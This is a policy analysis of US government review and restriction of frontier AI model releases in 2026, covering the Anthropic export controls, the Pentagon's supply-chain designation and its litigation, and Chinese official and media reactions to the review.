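On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter allowing a list of approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff to access Mythos 5. Fable 5 stayed switched off. He kept the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them, and customers got Fable 5 back the next day. A customer with staff in Canada had sued a week earlier, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

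The terms matter more here than the duration. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable "and future models". Commerce could reimpose the controls if the company did not meet these commitments. In an announcement that day, Anthropic promised government partners expanded early access to any model that advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power to help test it.

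Anthropic presents this as a continuation of nearly two years of cooperation, and it had been working with officials on the June order since April. It also says that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set by statute. So it might well have volunteered for the review anyway. But it made these promises while the government was keeping its main product off the market, and nobody can now tell how voluntary its participation is.

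### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Anthropic had been in dispute with the administration since the winter. It held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier developer to put models on classified networks. Its terms prohibited using the models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused.

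National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media on 27 February that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that the company posed a "significant supply chain risk". The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave the department 180 days to remove all Anthropic products and barred contractors from using them in work for the department.

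Hegseth had issued designations under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts, with opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin struck down one designation on 27 August. The statute behind it requires a risk of sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and she held that a supplier openly enforcing its contract terms did not fit that description. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), she also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out on AI policy.

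The federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The statute behind that designation covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product to disrupt its use. The majority reasoned that the Pentagon could reasonably doubt whether Claude would work when needed, because Anthropic trains restrictions into it that had sometimes stopped it from doing what government users asked. On this reading, the company's motive is irrelevant. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim because, in its view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

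In her dissent, quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Karen Henderson objected that a contractor would now have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat. She thought Congress had been worried about foreign saboteurs. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, more or less confirmed her description of the stakes when he welcomed the ruling because "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command".

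The second designation remains in force. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has overturned rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The request was still pending in late November.

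This dispute is evidence on both sides. The company is plainly not under state direction, since it refused the military's terms, sued the defence secretary and won in one court. But the government answered that refusal with a label normally meant for foreign threats, so it is trying to direct the company, or is at least making it harder for the next company to refuse. The other names on the list do not help Washington's case abroad either. *DeepSeek Order Raises Stakes For AI Supply Chain Diligence* (Howard and Lerman, 2026) describes new federal restrictions on the Chinese developer DeepSeek as the latest sign of how important supply-chain powers have become.

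### National security contracts and government shareholdings

Three days after the order on the review, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which turns the Pentagon's position in the Anthropic dispute into general policy for military and intelligence buyers. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* reports that agencies must write contracts so that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system the agencies depend on. They must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have repeatedly shown "a pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policies. NSPM-11 also gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise its main directive on autonomous weapons.

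Any army would want its software to keep working in a war, and a buyer is entitled to set terms. NSPM-11 also forbids national security agencies to use AI to censor speech or embed ideological bias. It does not cover the models that developers sell to the public. The worrying part is the phrase about a pattern of conduct, because it encourages officials to judge a supplier as a whole and not just the product it is selling.

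The government's shareholdings are unrelated to the review and are weaker evidence of state direction than people tend to assume. In August 2025 the government took about 10 percent of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion, using money that federal programmes had already awarded to the company or set aside for it. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most questions. A month earlier the Pentagon had agreed to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, which mines rare earths and makes magnets, in a deal that made it the company's largest shareholder. Neither company develops frontier models.

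These holdings would not make Intel a public body under the WTO test, since the Appellate Body held that even majority ownership is not enough. A foreign observer who wanted to show that American technology companies answer to the president would find stronger evidence in the events around the deal than in the shareholding itself. Two weeks before the deal, Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive resign, and he dropped the demand after the two men met.

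### The argument about de facto licensing

The Center for American Progress makes the fullest case that developers already need the government's permission in practice. It concedes that no single step created a licensing system and bases its argument on the sequence of steps.

Anthropic declined to pause a launch and lost the product. Two weeks later OpenAI accepted a restricted launch of GPT-5.6. Altman called it "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for general release, which describes the release as if it required a permit. OpenAI may have agreed freely, but it had just seen a competitor lose a product after refusing.

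Other features of the arrangement push developers to take part without any threat. *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, from the newsletter hightechir, points out that a developer can find out whether its model is covered only by approaching the government, because the benchmark is classified. It adds that taking part becomes a commercial advantage, because the government helps choose who gets early access. The newsletter also allows for the opposite outcome, in which nothing compels developers to take part and the framework stops mattering.

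The standard reply is that the order explicitly rules out licensing, and that clause was contested. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that Ryan Baasch, an official at the National Economic Council, joined Sacks in pushing for it while others wanted the review to be mandatory. According to Lennett, some officials had earlier talked in public about an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines in the United States. Those officials lost the argument, and a foreign reader should give that outcome some weight.

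The clause doesn't answer the charge, though. It limits what one section of one order authorises, and the government used export law against Anthropic, not that section. The government could keep its promise not to build a licensing system out of the review and still get the same result by other means.

A stronger reply, which defenders of the administration make less often, is that the government lacks the standing power to say no that a real licensing authority has. It has to find a statute each time, and the one it used in June fits so badly that a determined company might well have won in court. The dispute also concerned a specific report of a security flaw, and it ended within three weeks. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

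Courts can be too slow to rely on. Judge Lin struck down the designation almost six months after it was made, and a frontier model can be out of date by then. So even a company that expects to win has a strong reason to follow the government's instructions while it waits for a ruling.

On balance, "de facto licensing" is a fair description of June and early July 2026. For the period since the framework took effect, it is a reasonable suspicion, but outsiders cannot check it. If a developer declined the review, released a covered model anyway and faced no consequences, that would be decisive evidence against it. This could already have happened without outsiders knowing, since neither the covered models nor the participants are public.

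### The review alone and the whole

The review by itself is not state direction. The developer decides what to build, whether to submit it and when to release it, and the agencies examine one kind of capability for up to 30 days. Under Article 8 this is inspection, because the state does not direct the company's conduct. Under the WTO test, the developers exercise no governmental authority. A foreign copy of the Commerce rule would cover them, but only because they are headquartered in the United States.

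The list of trusted partners comes closer to state direction than the rest of the review. If officials remove a bank or a hospital from the list and the developer then turns that customer away, the government has made a decision about the release. The index of withheld emails does not show whether this has ever happened.

For 18 days in June the US government decided who could use Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and for about two weeks it largely decided who could use GPT-5.6. That was state direction of release in the ordinary sense of the words. A lawyer could argue that the shutdown of Fable was conduct on the instructions of the United States under Article 8, although the commission was thinking mainly of people whom a state recruits to help it. Even if that argument succeeded, nothing else Anthropic did that month would become an act of the state.

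There is little evidence that the US government directs AI development, which is a larger claim than that it controls when models are released. In June, it decided when two American companies could sell their newest models. It has also told its suppliers what terms it will accept, and has punished one of them for refusing. But there is no public sign that it has told any developer which models to train or what a commercial model may say about politics, which is the core of the Chinese system. A Chinese spokesman who said that Washington decides what American companies build would therefore be wrong.

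## How have Chinese officials and media described the review?

Between May and October 2026, Chinese outlets mostly described the review as voluntary, mild or a compromise. A 15 June article in the army's press came closest to alleging state direction. China's foreign and commerce ministries attacked American AI policy several times in those months over sanctions and the race for dominance, but neither appears to have commented on the review. The propaganda claim is therefore mostly wrong about what Beijing has said so far, although Chinese writers have already produced most of the material for an accusation of state direction.

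### The first week

Three days after Trump signed the order, the Shanghai business outlet Yicai covered it in *软干预？* ("Soft intervention?", 2026). In the article, Xiang Chen, a partner at the law firm Guantao who follows AI regulation around the world, calls the order a "soft" policy led by industry self-regulation. He points out that companies have no legal duty to take part and that the government cannot fine or ban those that refuse. He thinks the administration still puts development ahead of regulation, and that it intervened gently because of the risks that Mythos revealed.

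Xiang also warned that the arrangement could become "soft coercion" if companies cooperated to avoid a bad report or unwelcome attention from officials. This is close to the American argument about de facto licensing, but Xiang was describing companies' incentives and drew no conclusion about the American system or China's. He even thought the order would help AI companies preparing to go public, because investors now knew what kind of regulation to expect.

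Yicai quotes plainer language from Xinhua, the state news agency, which described an order on strengthening the review of AI models. Xinhua had described the May draft in the same way in *美媒曝白宫要强化AI尖端模型审查* (2026), a short item based on Politico's reporting. The Chinese word for review, *shencha*, can also mean censorship, but Xinhua's item uses it in the same sense as Chinese officials do for their own cybersecurity reviews.

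The financial news outlet Caixin called the executive order "regulatory" in the headline of *应对高级AI安全新挑战 特朗普发布监管行政令* (2026). It said the order was meant to avoid stifling innovation, bring government and business together and keep the United States dominant in AI and cybersecurity, a description much like one the White House might give.

The researchers at Fudan University who had treated the order as a compromise thought the White House wanted to see the strongest models early without the political consequences of a licensing system. They repeated, without objection, an American law firm's opinion that the order was far less prescriptive than the rules in China and the European Union. Their sharpest question was whether officials could keep security assessments from becoming "a new tool of political selection". They also cited an analyst at the Cato Institute in Washington who had a similar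 fear, that the NSA's discretion could set a precedent for targeting companies at odds with the government.

### The army newspaper's version

On 15 June *China National Defense News*, a People's Liberation Army newspaper, published an analysis by Wang Daning under the plain headline "US issues new version of AI executive order". China Military Online, the army's news site, posted it as *美发布新版人工智能行政令* (2026). People's Daily Online, the website of the Communist Party's main newspaper, carried it the same day.

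Wang accepts that the order formally keeps to the administration's policy of leaving innovation alone, but writes that in practice it gives federal agencies, especially the NSA, regular access to frontier models before release. In Wang's view, the government put the NSA and CISA in charge because it wants to use the tests to build a new "AI military-industrial complex" and keep control of the right to use frontier models. Wang expects the selection of trusted partners to become a government-run certification system, which would export American safety standards and create a "small circle" of approved organisations. Wang adds that voluntary participation could become mandatory in practice, because once a recognised standard exists, companies will have to prove to officials and customers that they meet it.

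This article is the best evidence for the propaganda claim, because it is about the review, an army newspaper published it, and the party's website republished it. But Wang accuses Washington of wanting control over who *uses* the models, and does not allege that officials choose what companies build. The phrase "military-industrial complex" also does not imply that the companies simply take orders. In President Dwight Eisenhower's 1961 warning, it meant an alliance in which arms makers gained influence over the government that bought from them.

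Much of the rest is ordinary policy analysis. Wang calls the order a compromise between innovation and security, and suggests that Trump also wanted to calm the public, about 70 percent of whom think AI is developing too fast. The article reports that American companies welcomed the order and repeats the Council on Foreign Relations' doubts about whether the agencies have the resources to carry it out. It gets one basic fact wrong, placing the 30-day review after a model's release in one sentence and before it in the next. Wang never mentions China's own approval system, either to excuse it or to accuse the Americans of hypocrisy.

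### Harsher readings after the June restrictions

Chinese commentary became more critical after 12 June, when the Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to switch off its newest models. The Fudan researchers changed their emphasis in less than three weeks. In Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), dated 24 June, the same team, now larger, considers the review together with NSPM-11, Trump's memorandum on military and intelligence use of AI, and the Anthropic dispute. They write that Trump first removed Biden's AI rules, then steered computing power, data and research towards national goals, and in 2026 moved to "direct intervention" in how companies deploy their models.

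The review belongs to the last step because, in their view, companies under the trusted-partner arrangement no longer decide on commercial grounds alone when and how a model spreads. Their conclusion refers to the "state-centric orientation of U.S. AI policy".

That is close to a charge of state direction, and it appeared in English as well as Chinese. But the authors also write that the administration does not want to approve every release, and they expect light regulation of industry to continue alongside strong intervention in security. They object mainly to exclusion, fearing that developing countries and open-source developers will find it harder to access the best models if Washington chooses its partners by their security profile.

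The business site Huxiu went further on 27 June, the day after OpenAI announced the restricted launch of GPT-5.6. It ran an essay from Weijin Research, which publishes on WeChat, under the title *美国政府对前沿AI模型实施事实上的许可制度* (2026), or "US government imposes a de facto licensing system on frontier AI models". The essay argues that the voluntary testing set up in June was quickly turning into pre-approval, and its own headline calls GPT-5.6 and Mythos 5 the first generation of models "licensed" by the White House.

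A Weijin Research essay treats the review as one of six tools that Washington had assembled. The others are staged launches, vetted customer lists, export controls, the Pentagon's supply-chain designation and the power to pull a model after release. Its clearest point is that a government that decides which customers get a model first can control how fast the model spreads without banning it. Most of its other evidence comes from the action against Anthropic, not from the review. The essay also sets out both companies' positions and quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, on why rules for individual models go out of date so quickly. It reads as business analysis and makes no case for China's system.

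The later headlines also drew on American reporting. On 18 July the technology desk of Phoenix, a Chinese-language media group, published *美媒：特朗普政府加强AI模型发布管控，科技巨头话语权遭削弱* (2026). The article, based on a CNBC story, reports that the Trump administration has tightened control over model releases and that the tech giants have lost some of their say. Phoenix also printed the White House's denial, in which an official said companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model.

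On 13 August the news site IT Home relayed a Wired report in *消息称美国 AI 网络安全审查机制未来很可能会覆盖前沿开源模型* (2026). Wired's sources thought the review would almost certainly extend to open-weight models within months. In its headline, IT Home called the review a cybersecurity review mechanism. A Chinese reader who suspected that Washington was running US AI companies could have found most of the evidence in translated American news, without relying on Chinese propaganda.

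### What the ministries attacked instead

Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning did not mention the order Trump had signed three days earlier when a reporter from the state broadcaster CCTV asked her on 5 June about the AI race between China and the United States. She replied that major countries should not own AI and that contest and rivalry should not dominate it. She also promoted China's proposal for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization and a conference in Shanghai (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on June 5, 2026*, 2026).

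The ministry was much blunter in April, before the White House had an order ready, when Washington accused China over the intellectual property of AI laboratories. Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026) reports that the spokesman Guo Jiakun called the claims groundless and demanded an end to "technological coercion".

The strongest official attack, on 27 July, was about possible sanctions and had nothing to do with the review. American officials had talked of sanctioning Chinese AI companies for distilling American models. China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) objected to the United States "politicizing and weaponizing" science and trade. Its spokesperson called the threat a typical example of "AI hegemony" and said it reflected a double standard, according to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). The ministry said many American companies had themselves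 distilled Chinese models.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for limits on the pace of frontier AI development and tighter restrictions on chip sales to China. The *Global Times*, a nationalist newspaper published by People's Daily, responded the next day with a Chinese-language commentary. According to HK01's *Anthropic籲放緩AI發展 環時：美國「科技右翼」端出冷戰劇本*, the commentary called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War script" meant to preserve Washington's monopoly on advanced technology. The newspaper treated Anthropic and the US government as partners, but attributed the plan to Amodei rather than to the government.

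The newspaper's English edition complained of nearly the opposite of state direction. In *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), Xin Qiang, an America specialist at Fudan, says Washington's worry about China is crowding out attention to safety and long-term risks. The article contrasts this with China, which it says has kept refining its regulations as the industry has grown. On this account, the American government regulates too little because it is determined to win. Guo, speaking for the foreign ministry the same day, criticised fear-mongering and "vicious competition".

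Chinese commentators treated the June cut-off of Anthropic's models mainly as an opportunity. World Journal's *川普管制前沿模型出口 反替中國開源AI廣告？* reports that the nationalist site Guancha relayed a Bloomberg column calling the restrictions free advertising for China's open-weight models. Tang Jie, founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, called the sudden restrictions deeply regrettable and said science should be global. His company released a new open-weight model that week.

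In October, commentary turned to the order requiring federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence". Mei Yang's headline in the *Greater Bay Area Review* said the United States was turning AI into a "national strategic competition project" (Mei (2026), *从“人工智能”到“超级智能”*). That is a broad claim of state direction, though about a different order.

Other Chinese scholars think the companies influence the government rather than the reverse. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) summarises an article by Jiang Yuhao, who argues that private technology giants shape government policy through their computing power, donations to universities and defence contracts. In *从技术到权力*, a journal article on Trump's AI strategy, Cai and Wang (2026) mention research on how the "tech right" influences the administration. A writer who thinks the companies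 have captured the government is unlikely to accuse it of directing them.

The harshest official language belongs to disputes other than the review:

| Date in 2026 | Speaker and standing | Subject | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Caixin, business media | The order | Regulatory order (监管行政令) |
| 5 June | Xiang, a lawyer, in Yicai | The order | Soft intervention (软干预) that could become soft coercion (软强制) |
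| 7 June | Fudan University, scholars | The order | Limited but important security adjustment |
| 15 June | Wang, army newspaper, on China Military Online | The order | AI military-industrial complex (人工智能军工复合体) |
| 24 June | Fudan University, scholars | The order, NSPM-11 and the Anthropic dispute | State-centric orientation |
| 27 June | Weijin Research, in Huxiu, business media | GPT-5.6, the Anthropic cut-off and the order | De facto pre-approval (事实上的预审批) |
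| 18 July | Phoenix, relaying CNBC | Control of model releases | Tighter control (加强管控) |
| 27 July | Commerce ministry, in China Daily | Threatened sanctions | AI hegemony, double standard |
| 13 September | *Global Times* commentary, in HK01 | The slowdown debate | Cold War script (冷戰劇本) |
| 14 September | Foreign ministry, in Chen | The slowdown debate | Fear-mongering |
| 15 October | Mei, commentator | The "super intelligence" order | National strategic competition project (国家战略竞争工程) |

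### Which accusations suit Beijing

Accusing Washington of directing its AI companies does damage only if the audience thinks governments should not direct them. Chinese officials are badly placed to make that argument. According to one contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, China has introduced dozens of binding and non-binding documents on generative AI, while the United States has mostly relied on existing law. Chinese leaders also openly praise a "new whole-nation system", in which the state concentrates money and talent on technologies it considers vital.

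Accusing the United States of "hegemony" carries much less of that risk because the charge is about harm to other countries and doesn't depend on what China does at home. The charge also fits Beijing's appeal to developing countries, which have more reason to fear losing access to American models than to care about OpenAI's independence. The "double standard" accusation worked in July because the ministry could point to American companies that had distilled Chinese models.

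None of the writers and officials in the table accuses the Americans of hypocrisy over the review, though the charge is an obvious one. A Chinese official who made it would have to present the American and Chinese systems as alike, and would come close to conceding that the original American criticism of China's system was fair.

Beijing could more easily claim vindication. A Chinese diplomat could say that even the Americans had discovered they could not leave AI to the companies. The Fudan researchers almost said this on 7 June, when they wrote that the administration had begun to accept that deregulation and corporate self-governance were not enough. If Chinese officials took up that argument, it would strengthen the precedent claim (that government approval of models comes to look normal) more than the propaganda claim.

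Diplomacy may also explain the restraint. Tsinghua University's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* notes that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. In late September the two governments agreed on a formal mechanism and scheduled the next session for November, according to ChinaTechNews. A ChinaFile contributor writes that Beijing's official reaction to Mythos was muted and that Chinese officials had unsuccessfully asked for access to the model. Beijing has little to gain from mocking US testing of dangerous models while it wants to discuss them with Washington and get access to one.

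But the commerce ministry complained of AI hegemony in July despite the dialogue. A simpler explanation for why it complained then and not in June is that American sanctions would hurt Chinese companies and the review does not.

The argument about vocabulary also has exceptions. Wang did criticise government control, so even the army's press allows that criticism. It worked there because Wang tied government control to the military and American hegemony, arguing that the American security services would use the models to dominate others. If a Chinese ministry ever attacks the review, it will probably follow Wang and say that Washington has militarised its AI companies, rather than complain that they have lost their independence.

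### How much the silence proves

This sample of about twenty articles and statements, the latest from mid-October, is a tiny part of what Chinese media published on American AI policy in 2026. It excludes television and Weibo, as well as China's output in Arabic, Spanish and French, where an accusation aimed at foreign customers might well appear first. The foreign ministry takes questions on most working days, so one briefing at which Mao did not mention the order is weak evidence about the rest. Spokespeople also tend to answer what reporters ask, and perhaps nobody asked about the review. The sample is enough to show that Chinese writers have described the review in several ways, but it cannot establish that no official has called it state direction.

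The silence so far is also a poor guide to next year. The party can give state media a common line at short notice, and the arguments are already in print. They would be useful to Beijing if Washington justified wider bans on Chinese models by saying that their makers answer to the Communist Party. The federal restrictions on DeepSeek are a step in that direction. A Chinese spokesman could respond to such bans by pointing out that OpenAI shares its list of early customers with the White House, as Huxiu reported in June. Beijing would also have more reason to accuse Washington of directing AI development if the AI dialogue broke down, or if it emerged that American officials had removed a Chinese-owned company from a list of trusted partners. In the second case, the commerce ministry would have a company to defend.

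## Would China's leaders believe it and change course?

China's leaders may well believe that Washington steers its AI companies, but nothing public suggests that the review convinced them. The Chinese measures of 2026 that look most like a reaction have other explanations, chiefly the hacking ability of American models and American limits on chips. The best reason to think China's leaders would believe it is research on how governments misread each other. The closest precedent is a pair of White House reports from 2016, which Chinese planners seem to have taken more seriously than the next American administration did.

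### Why rivals look more coordinated than they are

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the American political scientist Robert Jervis argued that governments usually see a rival as more centralised, planned and coordinated than it is. One reason is that people tend to fit scattered events into a pattern and make too little allowance for accidents and blunders. Another is that officials know the bargaining and confusion behind their own government's decisions, but see only the finished decisions of a foreign one and look for a purpose that would explain them. They also learn about a rival's policy mainly from its diplomats. If another department then does something the diplomats never mentioned, they suspect deceit, although the diplomats may not have known about it.

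Jervis described a related mistake: a government that suffers from another's actions tends to assume it was the intended target.

A government can mistake another's poor coordination for a signal, as happened during the Vietnam War. In December 1966 American aircraft bombed targets near Hanoi just as Polish diplomats were arranging secret talks between the two sides. Washington had approved the targets weeks earlier, bad weather had delayed the first raids, and few of the military planners knew about the diplomacy. Hanoi took the bombing as deliberate pressure, and the talks collapsed after further raids.

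From Beijing, the events of June 2026 could easily look planned. Within four weeks, Trump signed the review order and the memorandum on military and intelligence AI, the Commerce Department cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models, and OpenAI announced a government-vetted launch. But officials in Washington had fought over the review for weeks, Trump had abandoned one signing after a phone call, and the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic without consulting other agencies. The Fudan University scholars interpreted these events as stages of a single strategy, much as Jervis would predict.

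His argument only partly fits this case, because he was writing about coordination inside a government, and the reaction claim also requires Chinese leaders to think that private companies take orders. Some Chinese scholars believe instead that the companies influence the government. American infighting is also unusually easy to follow from abroad, since much of it reaches the press within days. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, officials in Beijing realised in November that divisions within the administration were driving its latest technology restrictions, which gave them a reason to stay close to Trump. They would have had little reason to court one part of the government against another if they had thought Washington was acting on a single plan.

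### How much the word "voluntary" can convey

Economists call a statement cheap talk if it requires no sacrifice, binds nobody and is hard to check. A costly signal is an action that a government would be unlikely to take unless its message were true. In 1997, the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signal. A government can sink costs, by giving something up now, or tie its hands, by making it damaging to go back on its word later.

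Calling the review voluntary should do little to persuade a Chinese official that Washington does not direct its AI companies, because a government that did direct them would almost certainly call it voluntary too. Suppose the official thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Washington directs the companies, and that a government would call the review voluntary with 95 percent probability if it directed them and 99 percent if it did not. Hearing the word should then lower the official's estimate that Washington directs them from 50 percent to 49.

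Now suppose a developer publicly refuses the review, releases a covered model anyway and suffers no consequences. If the official thinks this has a 10 percent chance of happening under state direction and a 60 percent chance otherwise, the official's estimate of the probability of state direction should fall from 50 percent to about 14 percent. These numbers are invented, but the official learns from an event only to the extent that the two kinds of government would behave differently.

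The NSA's part in the review gives Beijing little evidence about who decides what OpenAI builds, because a government might involve its best hackers whether or not it directed the company's work. It is better evidence for the separate fear that American spies will get new hacking tools early. The government's choice of leader for the Super Intelligence Force also supports that fear. According to Aktuálně.cz's *Experti varují před AI, Trump brzdit nechce*, a Czech report based on Reuters, its head is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

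Chinese officials have also seen Anthropic refuse the Pentagon's terms, sue, and win in one court, which would be hard to explain if American developers simply took orders. But Anthropic lost its main product for 18 days and remains under a supply-chain designation. An official who followed this would probably conclude that American companies can resist their government, but that doing so hurts their business.

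General reassurance about American intentions has the same weakness. On 1 December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said that the United States was "not pursuing the strangulation of China", according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The same day, China's commerce ministry accused Washington of trying to suppress Chinese AI through rules on advanced chips and remote access to computing power, as Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’* reported. The ministry was objecting to actions American agencies had already taken, which Colby's remarks did not change.

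Cheap talk can carry information when the speaker and the listener want similar enough things, as the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982. China and the United States both want to avoid an AI accident that starts a war, so each has some reason to believe what the other says about accidents, but much less reason to believe what it says about hacking.

### The American reports of 2016 and China's plan of 2017

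On 12 October 2016 the Obama White House published two documents on AI. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* made 23 recommendations on matters such as safety, fairness, government use and training for workers. *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* set out seven priorities for federally funded research. It included a chart showing that Chinese researchers had overtaken Americans in the number of papers on deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI. Neither document provided new money or gave the government any say over what companies developed. A third report, on jobs, followed in December, a month before Obama left office.

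Chinese research institutes translated the reports and wrote about them at length. Chinese commentators often wrote that the United States had raised AI to the level of "national strategy" (国家战略), which made an outgoing administration's research priorities sound like a mobilisation. The Trump administration did not launch its own national AI initiative until February 2019.

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The plan called for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The State Council wrote that the major developed countries were treating AI as a major strategy for competitiveness and national security, and were rushing to issue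 plans and policies. The passage names no country. The American reports were the most prominent documents it could have meant, but Canada and Japan had also announced national AI strategies in March 2017.

It is hard to say how much the American reports mattered, because the plan had several other causes. In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), Elsa Kania, an analyst of the Chinese military, treats a Go match as a turning point. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and people in China came to call this a "Sputnik moment". Kania also shows how closely Chinese military thinkers followed the Pentagon's plans for AI. Those plans must have alarmed them more than a civilian research strategy did.

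Chinese work on AI policy was also well under way before October 2016. In *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018), Jeffrey Ding, then at Oxford, traces the plan back through earlier documents, including a three-year AI programme from May 2016. The Chinese Academy of Engineering had started a study of "AI 2.0", led by the computer scientist Pan Yunhe. A Carnegie Endowment history of Chinese AI policy puts most weight on economics, describing leaders who wanted new sources of growth and were encouraged by state-led successes such as 5G. Much of the money was also in place. From 2013 to 2018, local and central authorities set up an average of 238 government venture capital funds a year, and the plan directed this existing system toward AI.

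The American reports probably helped Chinese officials argue for an AI plan and may have sped it up, but China would very likely have made one without them. The episode shows that Chinese planners can read a modest American document as part of a national drive. But those reports were about developing AI, while the review is about inspecting it, so it gives Chinese planners less to copy or to fear missing out on.

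Many American officials then made much the same mistake about China, reading the 2017 plan as a blueprint that the whole country would carry out. Ding found that ministries, companies, laboratories and local governments were pursuing their own interests in the plan's name.

### The call for a Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, proposed something much closer to state direction than a pre-release review. Its first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as people at every kind of mental work. The original Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb under army control. Congress did not adopt the proposal, and critics said the commission had offered little evidence of a Chinese project to race against.

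No Chinese policy document appears to cite the recommendation as a reason for new spending or controls, and Beijing's next moves don't look like a response to it. When the Politburo, the party's top leadership, held a study session on AI in April 2025, Xi Jinping stressed technological self-reliance and practical applications. In August 2025 the State Council set targets for spreading AI through the economy, including an adoption rate above 70 percent for AI agents and smart devices by 2027. This is only weak evidence about what Xi believed, because a government that had concluded it was in a secret race to superhuman AI might have said the same things in public.

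In a November 2025 order, Trump himself launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme to apply AI to scientific research, and called it comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The programme does not direct what OpenAI or Anthropic build. But Chinese leaders looking for proof of a state-run American AI effort could nearly have found it in that order, six months before anyone signed one on pre-release review.

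### Chinese measures in 2026 and the reasons given

The first change, which Tech Policy Press reported in July, is a move towards keeping China's most capable models closed. The reported motive is fear of American cyberattacks, which is a worry about capabilities. The change also seems to have been slow or partial. In September, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Tribune, still described Chinese developers as promoting open-weight models, partly because security teams can inspect and modify them.

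Chinese authorities have also told users to uninstall and avoid Anthropic's models. Anthropic officially bars users in China, and Beijing has never approved an American model for use there, but officials had tolerated researchers and engineers using the models through overseas proxies. According to Tech Policy Press, the authorities cited security flaws that they said allowed American surveillance of users. This is the Chinese measure most relevant to the review, since users who fear American spying will not be reassured that the NSA may examine a model before its release. But the reported reason is a flaw in the product, and China had already been replacing foreign software in sensitive places for years for much the same reason.

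The state security minister, Chen Yixin, was more specific. In a government outlet, he warned that the strongest American models, including Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, could endanger the computer systems China most depends on, and he called for stronger AI security overall. As The Tribune reports it, his warning concerned what the models can do, so it would have applied equally if no American agency had ever seen them.

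China's newest safety rules are even harder to explain as a reaction to the US. In May, before Trump signed the order, three Chinese agencies issued a policy requiring developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, interrupting and reversing improper behaviour. Regulators have since begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. The Tribune traces the concern with loss of control to a framework China published in September 2024.

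Export controls are the American policy that Chinese ministries publicly respond to. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, which Chinese companies had been renting in data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. In its statement on 1 December, the commerce ministry also objected to American sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups and to proposed limits on investment. The complaints that Global Times reported did not include pre-release review.

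If Beijing changed course because it saw the US review as state direction of AI, it would have little apparent reason to hide that. It could justify banning Anthropic's models, or closing China's own, by saying that the US had put its intelligence agencies in charge of AI. Still, stated reasons can be false, and a security ministry has no duty to explain itself.

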